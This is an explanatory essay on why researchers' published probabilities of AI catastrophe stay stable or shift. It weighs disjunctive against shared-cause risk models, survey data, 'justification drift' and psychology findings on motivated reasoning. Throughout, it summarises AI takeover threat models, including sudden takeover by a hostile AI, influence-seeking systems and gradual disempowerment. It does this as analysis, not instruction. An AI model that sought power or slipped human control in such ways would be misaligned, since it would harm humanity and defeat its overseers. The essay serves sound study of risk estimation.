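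Nate Soares made a more confident version of this argument in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022). People kept telling him that his pessimism seemed to require a long run of unlikely events. He replied that "destroying the world is the default" and that survival requires many things to go right, so he put the chance of ruin from misaligned AI above 90% within our lifetimes. He argued that the leading organization probably needs a lead of several years, unless all its rivals are very cautious. He also argued that researchers have to do much of the technical work before they have a real AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI with roughly the full range of human abilities) to study, and that the people in charge have to tell real solutions from fake ones under great pressure and keep the technology from leaking.

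People often claim both that catastrophe is the default and that there are several separate dangers, but these claims have different implications for the estimated odds when a scenario turns out to be wrong. If catastrophe is the default, the scenario is only a detail about how it happens, so the odds should stay about the same. They should fall if the dangers are separate, because each scenario then accounts for some of the risk.

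### If the routes are independent

Suppose there are n routes to catastrophe, that route i has probability pᵢ, and that whether one route happens has no bearing on the others. People avoid catastrophe only if every route fails, so

P(D) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ) = 1 − Π(1 − pᵢ)

If five independent routes to catastrophe each have a 5% chance, the total chance is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 22.6%. If one route turns out to be impossible, the total falls to 18.5%. Someone who has ruled out one route should therefore lower their estimate by about four points, which few readers would notice.

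This view depends on the routes being about equally likely, but a person's favored scenario is usually the one they consider most likely. If one route has a 20% chance and three others have 5% each, and all four are independent, the total is 31.4%. Lowering the first route to 5% cuts the total by about two-fifths, to 18.5%.

Ruling out a route lowers the total chance of catastrophe by that route's probability times the chance that none of the others happens. The defense therefore works best for people who are already very pessimistic. If the other routes together carry a 90% chance, ruling out a route with a 50% chance lowers the total only from 95% to 90%. If the others carry a 10% chance, the total falls from 55% to 10%.

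Soares's figure is at the pessimistic end, and Carlsmith's original 5% is near the optimistic end. According to *Threat Model Literature Review*, Carlsmith treated the 5% as a lower bound because catastrophe could also happen in ways that break his assumptions, and he would have added a couple of percentage points for those. By that accounting, giving up his main scenario would have lowered his estimate from about 7% to about 2%, so he could not have kept the same number by pointing to the other routes.

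A disjunction can also make one step of an argument more likely without adding a separate route to catastrophe. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) calls its claim that AI able to do science and engineering could quickly outperform people disjunctive, because any one of several advantages, such as speed or mathematical ability, would be enough. But the AI would still need goals that conflict with ours. If the step about abilities is 90% likely and the remaining steps together have a 40% chance given that one, the chance of catastrophe by this route is 36%. Certainty about abilities would raise it only to 40%. EA Forum's *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* adds that real disasters mix conjunctive and disjunctive patterns. For example, one might happen if two conditions both hold, or if a third holds by itself.

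### If the routes share a cause

Yudkowsky and Soares rely more on a shared cause in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Clara Collier, reviewing the book in *Asterisk Magazine*, wrote that it depended on an intelligence explosion, the runaway AI self-improvement described in Yudkowsky's early writing. The alignment researcher Max Harms disagreed in *Contra Collier on IABIED*, pointing out that the AIs in the book's example scenario can't improve themselves much and don't become vastly superintelligent until people have already lost power. He wrote that Yudkowsky and Soares designed the scenario this way to show that their core argument doesn't depend on either development. The book also allows for thousands of superhuman AIs instead of one. Harms quotes its claim that the future could go in many ways, but that these "all lead to the same place" once events like those in the scenario get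 under way.

On this view, the odds of catastrophe depend on whether someone builds AI that can overpower humanity without knowing how to control its goals. Suppose a person gives this a 30% chance and thinks it would certainly lead to catastrophe, with a 20% chance of a sudden takeover and a 10% chance of a gradual one. If they then learn that a sudden takeover is impossible, the chance of a gradual one rises to 30% and the total stays the same.

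Under this structure, ruling out a sudden takeover doesn't lower the total, so a stable number is expected. By the same reasoning, a convincing description of a gradual takeover shouldn't raise the total, because it only describes how part of the 30% would happen. A description could still raise it by convincing someone that the underlying problem is more likely or harder to survive. But someone who treats every new scenario as a further reason to worry and dismisses every failed scenario as a detail is using the independent model for bad news and the shared-cause model for good news, so their number can only go up.

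Having a person write down their probabilities is one way to check which model they hold. *We made a map of the Doom Debate*, by participants in the training program AI Safety Camp, describes a tree of possible futures in which the branches at each level exclude one another. Each branch has a probability of happening and a probability of doom if it does. This extends the earlier formula for fast and gradual takeoffs to any number of branches. Probability can move between any two branches without changing the total probability of doom only if all the branches are about equally dangerous, so someone who believes in a shared cause should be willing to give each branch a similar probability of doom.

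Harms and Collier disagree about whether slow progress would be nearly as dangerous as fast progress. Harms compares building powerful AI to deflecting an asteroid with only one chance. People may have learned a great deal from earlier spaceflight, but they would still have to succeed on the first try. Likewise, AI developers might learn something useful from an AI that tries to take over and fails, but they would still have no experience with one strong enough to succeed. However, he agrees that a long period with weaker systems would probably improve people's skill at alignment. This implies that slow progress would be at least slightly safer, so someone who shares his view and comes to expect slower progress should lower their odds of catastrophe a little.

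Collier replied that her wording about the intelligence explosion had been too extreme, but she still held that the book's scenario makes no sense without a radical discontinuity between the first AGI and the systems before it. If she is right, the cause that the different routes supposedly share depends partly on the speed of progress, and researchers who stop expecting a sudden jump should lower their odds of catastrophe considerably.

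Someone who thinks the scenarios share a cause should also change their odds substantially when they see evidence about that cause. Kokotajlo's 15-point revision in 2023 fits this pattern, because it came largely from how companies and governments were responding, which matters in almost any scenario.

### How much one scenario contributes for a typical researcher

The best evidence on how researchers divide the risk among scenarios is an August 2020 survey by Clarke and colleagues, published as *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021). They sent it to 135 AI safety and governance researchers, at organizations including MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, and got 75 responses. *Lessons learned running the Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* reports that they refined the questions in about ten walkthroughs before sending the survey.

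The survey asked people to suppose that an existential catastrophe due to AI had happened, and to divide the probability among five scenarios and an "other" category:

- "Superintelligence": a sudden takeover by a single hostile AI.
- Influence-seeking AIs: the second part of *What failure looks like*.
- Easy-to-measure goals: the first part of that essay.
- War: developments in AI cause or worsen a war between people.
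- Misuse: someone deliberately uses AI to cause the catastrophe.

The median was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five scenarios and 20% for "other". These medians don't add up to 100% because a few people gave very high figures to particular scenarios. The means were 15–18% for the five scenarios and 25% for "other".

The survey also asked how likely an existential catastrophe due to AI was, and the median answer was 10%. Combining the two medians gives a rough idea of how much ruling out one scenario would lower a person's total. If the total is 10% and the scenario accounts for a tenth of it, ruling out that scenario and changing nothing else lowers the total to 9%. A person who starts at 50% would fall to 45%. It therefore needs no special explanation if a typical respondent's number is almost unchanged after they drop one scenario.

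Individual researchers often had strong opinions about where the risk came from, even though the group's medians make it look evenly spread. Each scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more of the risk. If that person's total were 10%, ruling out the scenario would lower it to 3% or less. Nearly two-thirds of respondents gave at least three of the six options 10% or less each, so their probability was concentrated on the others. A particular researcher therefore can't defend their own number by citing the group's even spread.

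Clarke and colleagues also found that 69% of respondents had lowered their probability for the "Superintelligence" scenario since their first year in the field. The published results don't include changes in these respondents' total probability of catastrophe, but a large drop in one scenario would require a large rise in the others to keep the total stable. Suppose someone began with a total of 10%, with five points from this scenario and five from the others. If this scenario now makes up only a tenth of the total and the others still contribute five points, the total should be about 5.6%. For the total to stay at 10%, the others would have to rise to nine points.

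Some of these cases have a reasonable explanation. Clarke and colleagues note that people may have lowered the scenario's probability because they had come to think another catastrophe would happen first, not because they found a fast takeoff less plausible. Someone who now expects a war before a takeover has changed the order of the dangers, which is no reason to lower the total.

The survey has some weaknesses for this purpose. Respondents' median confidence rating was 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. In the LessWrong discussion of the survey, one of the organizers advised readers to treat the results cautiously, partly because the scenarios overlap. The data are also more than six years old and predate both GPT-4 and *Gradual Disempowerment*.

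The shares also can't show whether respondents thought the routes were independent or had one cause, since a person could divide the risk into tenths either way. Clarke reported only weak correlations between people's answers for different scenarios. Respondents who gave one scenario a high probability didn't reliably do the same for another, but this doesn't show that the scenarios themselves would happen independently.

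### Routes that fail together

Soares himself acknowledged that the problems on his list were related, so multiplying together the chances of solving each one would give too low a chance of survival. A civilization that can solve one of them is more likely to solve the others. No matter how many problems he listed, he wrote, his probability of survival could not fall below the chance that he was wrong about human competence. He thought that chance was small, citing the American government's response to COVID-19 as an example of what to expect, so he kept his odds of catastrophe above 90%. His argument therefore depends much more on his judgment of human competence than on the number of problems he listed.

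The view also depends on the premise that a misaligned AI would defeat humanity, and doubt about that premise would weaken every route on the list at once. The forum user titotal objected that the list takes the premise for granted without stating it. Rob Bensinger, who helped edit the essay, replied that human intelligence is easy to beat, because evolution never selected people for their ability to do science. He gave the example of AlphaGo Zero, which surpassed 2,500 years of human thinking about Go after about 72 hours of playing against itself.

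Suppose the same five routes, each at 5%, all require governments and companies to handle AI badly. Suppose also that this is 20% likely, and that each route has a 25% chance if it happens and none if it doesn't. Each route still has a 5% chance overall, but the total falls from 22.6% to 0.2 × (1 − 0.75⁵), or 15.3%.

How far the total falls depends on why a route drops out. If engineers find a fix that works only against that route, the total falls to 13.7%, a smaller fall than with independent routes. If a person learns that the route won't happen but not why, the total falls to 10.8%, because the reason may be that people are handling AI well, which would make the other routes less likely too.

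| How the routes are related | Total at first | Total after a route weakens or drops out |
|---|---|---|
| Five independent routes at 5% | 22.6% | 18.5% |
| Independent routes, one at 20% and three at 5% | 31.4% | 18.5%, if the large one falls to 5% |
| Five routes at 5% that all need the same condition | 15.3% | 13.7% with a fix for one route; 10.8% if the news also bears on the condition |
| One cause, with routes that only divide the total | 30% | 30% |

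The forecast in *AI doom is not only disjunctive* shows how much dependence between risks can affect their total. It gives the first AGI project a 5.25% chance of causing doom, which would require four things: the AI has goals that give it a reason to take over (35%), its makers fail to align it (25%), it gains access to real-world resources (75%), and it is powerful enough to succeed (80%). Each figure after the first assumes that the earlier conditions hold. The forecast also predicts that people will build a very large number of AGIs, any of which could cause doom. If each project had an independent 5.25% chance of doing so, the total risk would pass 25% with six projects and reach 66% with twenty. The forecast puts the overall risk at only about 25%, because the outcomes are highly correlated and later projects should be safer.

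### Counting the ways to survive

Humanity also has more than one way to avoid catastrophe, and any one of them might be enough. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2025) describes four and uses them to produce rough estimates of p(doom). Scientific barriers may stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, or people may ban the research. If neither happens, powerful AI systems may have goals that keep them from destroying humanity, or people may be able to detect and disable the dangerous ones.

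Here catastrophe requires all four defenses to fail. If each has a 40% chance of saving humanity once the earlier ones have failed, the probability of catastrophe is 0.6⁴, or 13%. If each has only a 10% chance, it is 66%. The answer depends on these probabilities, even though a list of defenses makes survival look likely and a list of dangers makes doom look likely. *AI doom is not only disjunctive* makes the more general point that anyone can rewrite an event as a chain of necessary steps or as a set of alternatives. Even an event that needs ten steps has a 90% chance of happening if each step is 99% likely.

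Its author also thinks several items on Soares's list are almost certain to go right. One is that people who see themselves as working on alignment take part in AI development, which has basically already happened. Soares wrote that some of the requirements trade off against each other, so a good enough technical solution might make up for poor coordination. In that case, poor coordination alone would not be fatal, and the list would contain fewer separate routes to catastrophe than it appears to.

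Long lists also magnify small errors. Yudkowsky coined the term "multiple-stage fallacy" for dividing an event into many steps, giving each a modest probability and concluding that the event is very unlikely. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes the opposite mistake. With ten independent routes, estimating each at 4% instead of 2% raises the total probability from 18% to 34%. The essay adds that people rarely do this calculation explicitly. More often they just say that the case is disjunctive, so nobody can check how much each route is supposed to contribute.

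### Routes named before and after

A new route to catastrophe better justifies an unchanged estimate if the forecaster had already allowed for unknown routes. A careful forecaster in 2014 might have reserved a few percentage points for dangers nobody had described yet. When someone later described gradual disempowerment, the forecaster could have assigned it some of those points without changing the total. A forecaster who had reserved nothing should have raised the total on learning of the new route and lowered it when the old one came to seem less likely. These changes would cancel out only if they were about the same size. If new routes tend to appear just as old ones weaken, and the changes keep canceling out, chance becomes a less plausible explanation.

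The timing counts somewhat against this view. Clarke and colleagues wrote in 2021 that almost all the scenarios other than "Superintelligence" had become prominent only in the previous four years or so. Most of the scenarios that respondents described under "other" had no public write-up. But respondents gave this category 20%, so many of them were already leaving room for the unknown by 2020, and a new scenario since then need not have raised their totals.

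Defenders can reply that early writers knew about several routes and chose to stress one, and there is good evidence for this. Clarke and colleagues say in a footnote that Bostrom described many scenarios in *Superintelligence*, and that they were probably wrong to name the sudden takeover scenario after the book just because it is the one most people remember. *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* mentions several earlier lists, including Yudkowsky's half-joking 2003 table of ways for friendly AI to fail. In *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc* (2008), Yudkowsky discusses picturing several specific possibilities instead of one, and warns that being specific at all can introduce its own biases.

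*Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (Sotala, 2016) is the clearest early example, published three years before *What failure looks like*. Sotala listed four ways for AI to gain a decisive advantage over people. In one of them, AI makes up a growing share of the economy, which gives people stronger reasons to develop it and to hand over control. He added that the routes could combine, because an AI that had gradually gained great power might later find a way to become far more capable.

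Anyone who had Sotala's list in mind in 2016 could reasonably have switched from expecting a sudden takeover to expecting a gradual one without changing their total estimate much. But the list gives no probabilities, and a person can know about a route without assigning it much of the risk. Two years later, Sotala complained that most discussion still followed one story, which suggests that many people hadn't given the other routes much weight. To defend an unchanged number this way, a researcher needs an old estimate that gave the gradual route its own share.

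## The view that a stable number shows the conclusion came first

Few researchers published an estimate of that kind, so critics can explain a stable number by saying that researchers reached their conclusion first and used the scenarios only to support it.

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, called this pattern "justification drift" in *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, a 2018 talk to the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good. It happens when a community's reasons for being interested in AI change but its level of interest doesn't. He compared it to a check engine light, because it may be a sign of motivated reasoning and should make people more self-critical.

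Garfinkel also explained why the movement might drift without noticing. AI is fun to talk about, and an interest in it had become part of the movement's culture. Predictions about the distant future can't be checked for a long time. Outside criticism was weak because skeptical AI researchers rarely wrote detailed objections, and non-experts kept their doubts to themselves for fear of sounding ignorant.

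### Newcomers, converts and changes of emphasis

Ngo made the same point in January 2019 in *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety*, written after a conference where the variety of people's reasons for working on AI safety surprised him. He counted six arguments and thought a person could believe any one of them without the others. He wrote that having many arguments usually makes a conclusion more likely, but that weak arguments are easy to make up and one strong argument is worth more than many weak ones.

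Wei Dai, who had been writing about AI safety since its early days, replied that this was unfair to the field's founders. Dai said many of the supposedly new arguments had appeared in early discussions but received less attention. Dai's example was the early plan to put a single AI in charge of the world. People had favored it partly because they expected one system to pull ahead quickly, and partly because they feared that competition among many AIs would end badly whatever anyone did. That fear resembles the later gradual scenarios.

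Ngo said he had meant to assess the field as a whole, and listed what seemed to have changed over the previous decade. Researchers worried less about an AI rewriting itself and more about what happens as hardware scales up. More of them expected a slow takeoff. They also took more seriously the problem of aligning AI built with ordinary machine learning, and some had criticized the idea that advanced AI would relentlessly maximize a goal. He offered three possible explanations, which could all be partly true:

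- Newcomers joined because of the old arguments, then rejected them and came up with their own.
- Some of the original proponents changed their minds.
- The original proponents had stressed some of their beliefs more than others, or readers had misunderstood them, and only the emphasis changed.

He thought none of these reflected badly on anyone, but that either of the first two would be weak evidence against the importance of AI safety. Dai objected that even an important field would have some newcomers who disagree and some people who change their minds. They should count against the field's importance only if there were more of them than one would expect, and Dai didn't think there had been.

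Ngo answered that he was describing his own change of mind. He had found more shifting than he expected, which lowered his opinion of the original arguments from "absolutely incredible" to "very very good". Dai agreed that this made sense. For someone who hasn't yet looked, the effect of finding the shifting depends on how much more likely it would be if the concern were mistaken. Suppose a person gives two-to-one odds that the concern is sound, and thinks this much shifting has a 60% chance if the concern is sound and a 75% chance if it is mistaken. Seeing the shifting multiplies the odds by 0.8, which lowers the probability that the concern is sound from 67% to 62%. If the two chances were equal, even a large amount of shifting would leave the probability at 67%.

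Another commenter, Vaniver, suggested that people might drop an assumption because their argument no longer needs it, rather than because it was wrong. In the early picture, an AI had to improve itself because people seemed unlikely to build all the necessary abilities directly. Success with narrow AI systems made it more plausible that they could. If taking over the world requires 5 abilities instead of 500, the argument no longer needs self-improvement, and its conclusion becomes more likely.

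Ngo later added a note to the essay saying that he now saw four of the six arguments as aspects of one core argument, that people are about to create a second intelligent species that could end up in control. He also no longer considered it an AI safety problem that no human can safely hold absolute power, which had been another of the six. By his later judgment, then, much of the variety that had worried him came from how he had divided up the arguments.

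### Whether the old arguments got enough scrutiny

A year after Ngo's essay, a commenter in another forum discussion made the charge more bluntly, asking why researchers would shift to new arguments instead of refining the old ones if the old ones were sound. Someone replied that a new essay about a problem missing from *Superintelligence* doesn't show that the book was wrong. The critic accepted that some new work refined the old arguments, including work on "inner alignment", the problem that a trained system may end up with goals different from the ones its training rewarded. But the first half of *What failure looks like*, in which people gradually lose control, didn't seem to the critic to refine anything in Bostrom. The critic also thought it made little difference that the new arguments came from new people, who would have reused the old ones if they had found them convincing.

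New arguments from new people are weak evidence, to use Ngo's word, that the old arguments failed to persuade them. A researcher who finds an argument convincing has little reason to publish it again, and academic careers reward novelty.

Garfinkel thought the deeper problem was a lack of scrutiny. In 2018 he said that the published case for catastrophic AI accidents consisted mostly of *Superintelligence*, essays by Yudkowsky and a few shorter pieces, and that hardly anyone had gone through it point by point to say where it failed. He noted that it used hard-to-test concepts such as "optimization power". It also relied on the claim that human preferences are too subtle to state precisely, though machine learning systems had already learned behavior that nobody could state precisely, such as recognizing faces or flying a helicopter.

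In the interview *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), Garfinkel said he found some of the newer arguments more plausible than the older ones, but that many came down to a couple of blog posts from the past year. He wouldn't have felt comfortable recommending millions of dollars in spending, or large numbers of career changes, on that basis alone.

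In *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode* that month, Garfinkel added that beliefs had changed a good deal over the previous three years, though the evidence mostly hadn't. People could have published many of the arguments for gradual progress ten years earlier, and a few did. Machine learning had already largely overtaken older approaches to AI when *Superintelligence* came out. So the community had either been wrong to accept the old arguments for so long or been wrong more recently to adopt the new beliefs. He concluded on one of his slides that people who had missed the flaws in the old arguments should worry about their ability to judge the new ones. Dai objected here too, pointing to several posts in which he had raised problems with the classic arguments, and Garfinkel agreed that good critiques had existed for more than a decade.

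Garfinkel's account of the community's mood is evidence against the idea that its conclusion never changed. He remembered that around 2017 people thought the risk was very high and expected AGI to arrive suddenly, perhaps before a new student could finish a doctorate. By 2020 fewer expected a sudden jump or a very early arrival, and there was "less of a doom-y vibe". The critic in the other 2020 discussion also had the impression that researchers had become more optimistic as they came to accept gradual progress. If both are right, confidence in catastrophe fell along with confidence in the fast-takeoff argument, as it should have. People's interest in AI stayed constant, but a person can reasonably keep working on a risk after lowering their estimate of its probability from 30% to 10%.

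Garfinkel kept his conclusion and replaced his reasons, which is drift by his own definition. He no longer found the central argument of *Superintelligence* very compelling, but he still considered AI safety one of the best things to work on. In 2018 his reasons were that no other way of improving the far future was a sure thing, and that fewer than a hundred people in the world were working on AI with the long term in mind. He was open about the change, though, and his new reasons could stop holding. The second should have weakened as more people joined the field.

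Garfinkel's memory may not be typical. Max Daniel, another researcher who knew the institute well, told Garfinkel that his own memory was mostly different. Nearly everyone he could think of who had a considered opinion about the probability of doom or the speed of takeoff in 2017 still held roughly the same opinion in 2020. He thought the balance had changed mainly because younger researchers had arrived who agreed more with Christiano than with MIRI. Shah, one of those researchers, said his own experience was closer to Garfinkel's. On Daniel's account, the field's arguments changed while most individuals kept both their number and their scenario, so they weren't holding on to a conclusion after changing their minds about the reasons for it.

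### Language models and a book from 1879

Critics could make the charge more concrete once language models turned out to differ from the AI that early writers had imagined. In 2023 someone asked on LessWrong how people had changed their p(doom) in response. The questioner had heard many people raise it because AI was arriving sooner, but few lower it because of the kind of AI that had arrived. But language models tend to fall back on human wisdom, their reasoning is often visible as text, and they seemed hard to turn into something that rapidly improves itself. The questioner wrote that seeing the odds rise anyway felt very much like being in a cult.

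The answers varied. One person had expected that giving an AI the ability to pursue goals would take elaborate engineering, and raised their estimate when AutoGPT, a program that makes a language model carry out tasks by itself, appeared almost immediately. Another lowered theirs because it now seemed more likely that machines would learn what people mean by "good" before they were capable of serious deception. Someone else had changed their mind about the timing after GPT-2 in 2019 and saw GPT-4 mostly as confirmation. Others rejected the premise, saying events were well within the range they had expected.

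At least one participant lowered their estimate and said why, which one wouldn't expect from a group defending a fixed conclusion. But the people who answered were regulars on a forum where concern about AI was normal, and most of them found reasons not to lower theirs. One reply warned that people who raise their p(doom) whenever the public discussion goes badly may be counting the same evidence repeatedly, because they already expected it to go badly. This habit could keep estimates from falling.

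One reason for expecting catastrophe had clearly weakened, since GPT-4 seemed to understand human values fairly well. One commenter argued that MIRI's researchers should therefore think alignment somewhat easier than before, despite their objections. The usual objection is that an AI can understand human values without caring about them. That rebuts the claim that the whole argument has collapsed, but it doesn't explain why someone who once counted the difficulty of teaching machines about human values as part of the problem should still give exactly the same odds of catastrophe.

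In 2025 Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI startup Mechanize, joined a discussion of a chapter in George Eliot's *Impressions of Theophrastus Such* (1879) that imagines machines surpassing and replacing people. Readers were impressed by how modern the chapter seemed. Barnett argued that if the main reasons for expecting doom were already available in 1879, they can't depend much on technical facts about modern AI. He was talking only about people who think doom more likely than not, since it takes little evidence to believe that doom is possible. He suggested that their belief probably comes from something more abstract or philosophical, so the disagreement doesn't depend on technical arguments about deep learning.

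The strongest reply came from a researcher who treated the old argument as a starting point. This researcher thought that the danger of creating something smarter than people justifies a probability above 5% before looking at any actual system, and that technical facts can then move it a long way in either direction. Language models had made the researcher somewhat more optimistic, but developers' move to training AI to pursue long tasks by trial and error had been somewhat worrying. These changes largely offset each other, so modern machine learning hadn't moved the overall estimate much.

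Another participant argued that news about deep learning mainly changes estimates of when AGI will arrive. Someone may have long believed, for reasons unrelated to deep learning, that AGI would probably be disastrous, and become more worried only because benchmark scores suggest that it is close. Barnett answered that an early date doesn't by itself make doom likely, since people had always expected AGI eventually. He also pointed to the publicity for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which ties the book's prediction to AI built with "anything remotely like current techniques".

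Others accepted his description. One wrote that no technical fact about current systems had affected their estimate more than the simple argument, and that studying such systems to predict a superintelligence was like studying beetle neurons to predict a government. The conclusion did come first for these people, in that they held it before the evidence from deep learning existed. They may have reached it by sound reasoning, and the argument's age doesn't weaken it. But their number reflects a general judgment about intelligence and power, and a new scenario gives an outsider no further reason to trust it. A commenter in another discussion noticed how much depends on this starting point. When worried people ask how the world would look different if AI weren't going to kill everyone, they seem to assume that doom is the default and that evidence is needed to lower the probability.

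### What psychologists have found

Ziva Kunda's *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990) reviews earlier experiments and describes how a wish can affect a belief. Kunda distinguished the wish to be accurate from the wish to reach a particular conclusion. The second kind changes which memories people search and how strictly they judge the evidence. They still need a justification that seems reasonable to them, and they give up the conclusion if they can't find one.

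In one of Kunda's experiments, men and women read an article claiming that caffeine put women at risk of a disease. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine, and so had something to lose if the claim was true, found the article less convincing than women who consumed little. Men showed no such difference, and the women showed it only when the article described the disease as serious.

A researcher who reasons about AI risk in this way would look for a new scenario when an old one failed, and would judge it less strictly than an argument for safety. That fits the critics' description, but an honest researcher with other grounds for the conclusion would fit it too. Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand made a similar objection in 2020 to many experiments on political bias. People who reject unwelcome evidence may be protecting a cherished belief, or they may reasonably distrust evidence that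 conflicts with their other beliefs. Kunda could rule out much of the second explanation by changing the seriousness of the disease. No one has run a comparable experiment on estimates of AI risk.

Beliefs can also outlast their evidence when nobody wants them to be true. Craig Anderson, Mark Lepper and Lee Ross showed this in *Perseverance of Social Theories* (1980). They gave participants two case studies of firefighters, which suggested to some that people who take risks make better firefighters and to others that they make worse ones. The experimenters then told many of them that the cases were invented and asked what they thought the true relationship was. These participants still leaned towards the relationship their cases had suggested.

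The results suggested that explaining the relationship helped the belief survive. Someone who has worked out why risk-takers make good firefighters still has a plausible-sounding explanation after learning that the case studies were fake. Detailed stories about AI takeover could have the same effect on their writers and readers. In a 1982 study, Anderson found that beliefs persisted less when people were asked to explain the opposite relationship.

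Later studies confirm the effect but suggest limits to it. Cathy McFarland, Adeline Cheam and Roger Buehler (2007) reproduced it with false test scores. People went on believing their scores after hearing that the scores were false, but much less so when they also heard that the test itself was fake. Nathan Walter and Riva Tukachinsky (2020) combined 32 studies of corrected misinformation, with 6,527 participants. On average, the misinformation still had some influence after the correction, but it was small, a correlation of about 0.05.

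These experiments are only a rough guide to AI researchers, who have years to reconsider and colleagues who argue with them. However, no experimenter tells them that their evidence was invented. The case for a fast takeoff weakened gradually, remained in dispute and later partly recovered, so researchers never all had to rethink their views from scratch at the same time.

### Anchoring, deference and who stays

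An estimate can also stay the same because of anchoring. A person who once said 30% may start from that figure each time someone asks and adjust too little. Anchoring should slow movement in either direction. Motivated reasoning should make the estimate slow to fall and quick to rise if the person wants to believe in the danger, or the reverse if they want to believe in safety. A single unchanged number can't show which is the cause, but a series of estimates made after both good and bad news might.

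Deference is different because the number comes partly from other people, as Hinton's adjusted estimate openly does. Garfinkel thought the effective altruism community had deferred too much on AI, and on this point Daniel agreed with him. Daniel remembered people in 2016 and 2017 closely interpreting brief, cryptic, second-hand remarks from some supposed authority. At one point the people around him worried because "people at OpenAI" expected AGI soon, although nobody was sure who these people were or how soon they meant. A number borrowed this way should change when respected people change theirs. If many people borrow from one another, their agreement also looks like much more evidence than it is.

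Selection can keep a group's average steady even if individuals change their minds. Suppose ten researchers all put the chance of catastrophe at 30%. Five of them stop believing in a fast takeoff, lower their estimates to 5% and leave for other work. A survey of the five who remain still gives an average of 30%, although the average for the original ten has fallen to 17.5%. Selection can't explain why one person's estimate stayed the same.

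It also affects who hears the arguments. The 2020 discussion began from a model in which people hear a claim's supporters in rounds and drop out when they aren't convinced. If each round convinces half of the listeners, whether or not the claim is true, 125 people out of 1,000 are left after three rounds, and all of them believe it. To them, it looks as though everyone who has studied the question carefully agrees. One reader replied that people who stay long enough also hear the counterarguments, and may end up better informed than those who left early. That depends on somebody having written good counterarguments.

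Nuño Sempere, a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety, wrote an essay on why high estimates of AI risk made him uneasy. He said that a small, intelligent community had spent years producing arguments for the danger, and that no comparable community had done so for the arguments against it. People who find AI risk absurd when they first hear about it go and do something else. A colleague he quotes compared this to Christian apologetics, where believers have an answer to every common objection because far more people work full-time on defending the faith than on refuting it. If skeptics had to spend years on their case, it might be much stronger.

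Sempere also noticed that people often become more worried about AI after moving to the San Francisco Bay Area, where much of the community lives. He took this as a sign of social pressure, since people away from their usual surroundings are more receptive to many beliefs, true or not. People who move there also get closer to the engineers who build the systems, so some may have become more worried because of what they learned. His own probability of doom was about 10%, and he thought estimates of 70% or 80% within our lifetimes were probably incorrect.

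One person replied to Sempere that the imbalance matters less than it seems, because people in this community look for flaws in their own arguments more than apologists do, and both sides have had a long time to find the important considerations. On this view, even if ten times as much effort goes into finding reasons to worry, the extra effort matters little once people are looking for their thousandth argument. The colleague who made the comparison with apologetics also said that selection doesn't make a belief wrong. Defenders of evolution, for example, were right even though they had built up a similar stock of ready answers to creationists.

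### The same charge against skeptics

Skeptics of AI risk have motives too. Companies and investors profit from building AI, and many people hope it will cure diseases, perhaps in time to save them or their families. Worried researchers often share these hopes. One of them wrote that group loyalty and the wish to be proved right push people like him towards believing in doom, but that most people who fear AI also love technology and would be delighted to find a good argument for going ahead. He felt strongly tempted to overrate the arguments for safety. *At Least Bias Is Bipartisan* (Ditto et al., 2019) combined 51 experiments and found that liberals and conservatives favored information that suited their side to about the same degree. This makes it unwise to assume that only one side of the AI debate is biased, though it doesn't prove that both are equally biased.

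Skeptics have also been accused of changing their reasons while keeping their conclusion. A participant in the 2023 discussion complained that, as soon as language models became popular, the reason for not worrying changed from "AI doom is science fiction" to "AI doom just won't happen". This charge has the same weakness as Garfinkel's and Ngo's, since different people may have given the two reasons. A skeptic also has the same defense as a worried researcher. Catastrophe requires several things to go wrong, so someone who wrongly expected AI to stay weak may still have had good reason to think people would keep it under control.

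The complaint about scrutiny applies to skeptics as well. Bengio, in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, writes that many of the arguments he hears for not worrying are intuitions from people who feel certain but offer no convincing chain of reasoning. In another forum discussion, a critic of a list of reasons for optimism objected that not even one blog post had tried to find flaws in most of them. Bengio adds that, with so much at stake, people should want very strong evidence before concluding there is nothing to worry about. The high stakes are a good reason to take a 5% risk seriously, but they can't justify putting the risk at 50%.

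Adamczewski noted in 2019 that it is often unclear which argument motivates a particular person. Accusations of motivated reasoning therefore tend to be guesses about a group, and the published estimates contain hardly any individual cases to support them.

Even a proven motive wouldn't show that the conclusion is false. If somebody would have said 50% whatever the evidence was, others can't learn anything about AI from that number. They should ignore it rather than lower their own estimates, and they still have to judge the arguments. In Ngo's nuclear example, which he credited to the researcher Beth Barnes, one early fear was that the weapons would start a chain reaction far larger than anyone expected. That fear turned out to be mistaken, but someone who dropped it would have been right to stay just as worried, because governments might use the weapons on purpose or set them off by accident.

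## The view that the numbers are too coarse to show stability or change

People who defend a steady estimate, or criticize someone for clinging to it, need to know that it was steady. They can know this only if each published figure was a fairly precise measure of what the person believed at the time. When Christiano published his own figures in April 2023, he said they were not that precise, telling readers to treat his percentages as having "0.5 significant figures". One significant figure is enough to tell 20% from 30%, so he was claiming less precision than that.

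Paul Christiano said he gave different numbers on different days. Sometimes he had considered new evidence, but normally the number was an imprecise expression of a belief that varied from day to day, so he might say 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after. Only one of his estimates, the 15% chance that AI systems built by people would take over, had much to do with his job, and he didn't recommend deferring even to that one. Someone who replied with similar estimates thought the resemblance mostly showed how uninformative explicit probabilities are on this subject.

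### How much two statements can show

Log-odds allow this daily variation to be compared with a real change of mind. The log-odds of a probability p are the natural logarithm of p/(1−p), and equal steps on this scale correspond to equal strengths of evidence. Christiano's three answers of 33%, 50% and 66% have log-odds of about −0.7, 0 and 0.7, so they span about 1.4 units. The fall from 34% to 18% in the earlier example, where a person stops expecting a fast takeoff, is only about 0.85 units.

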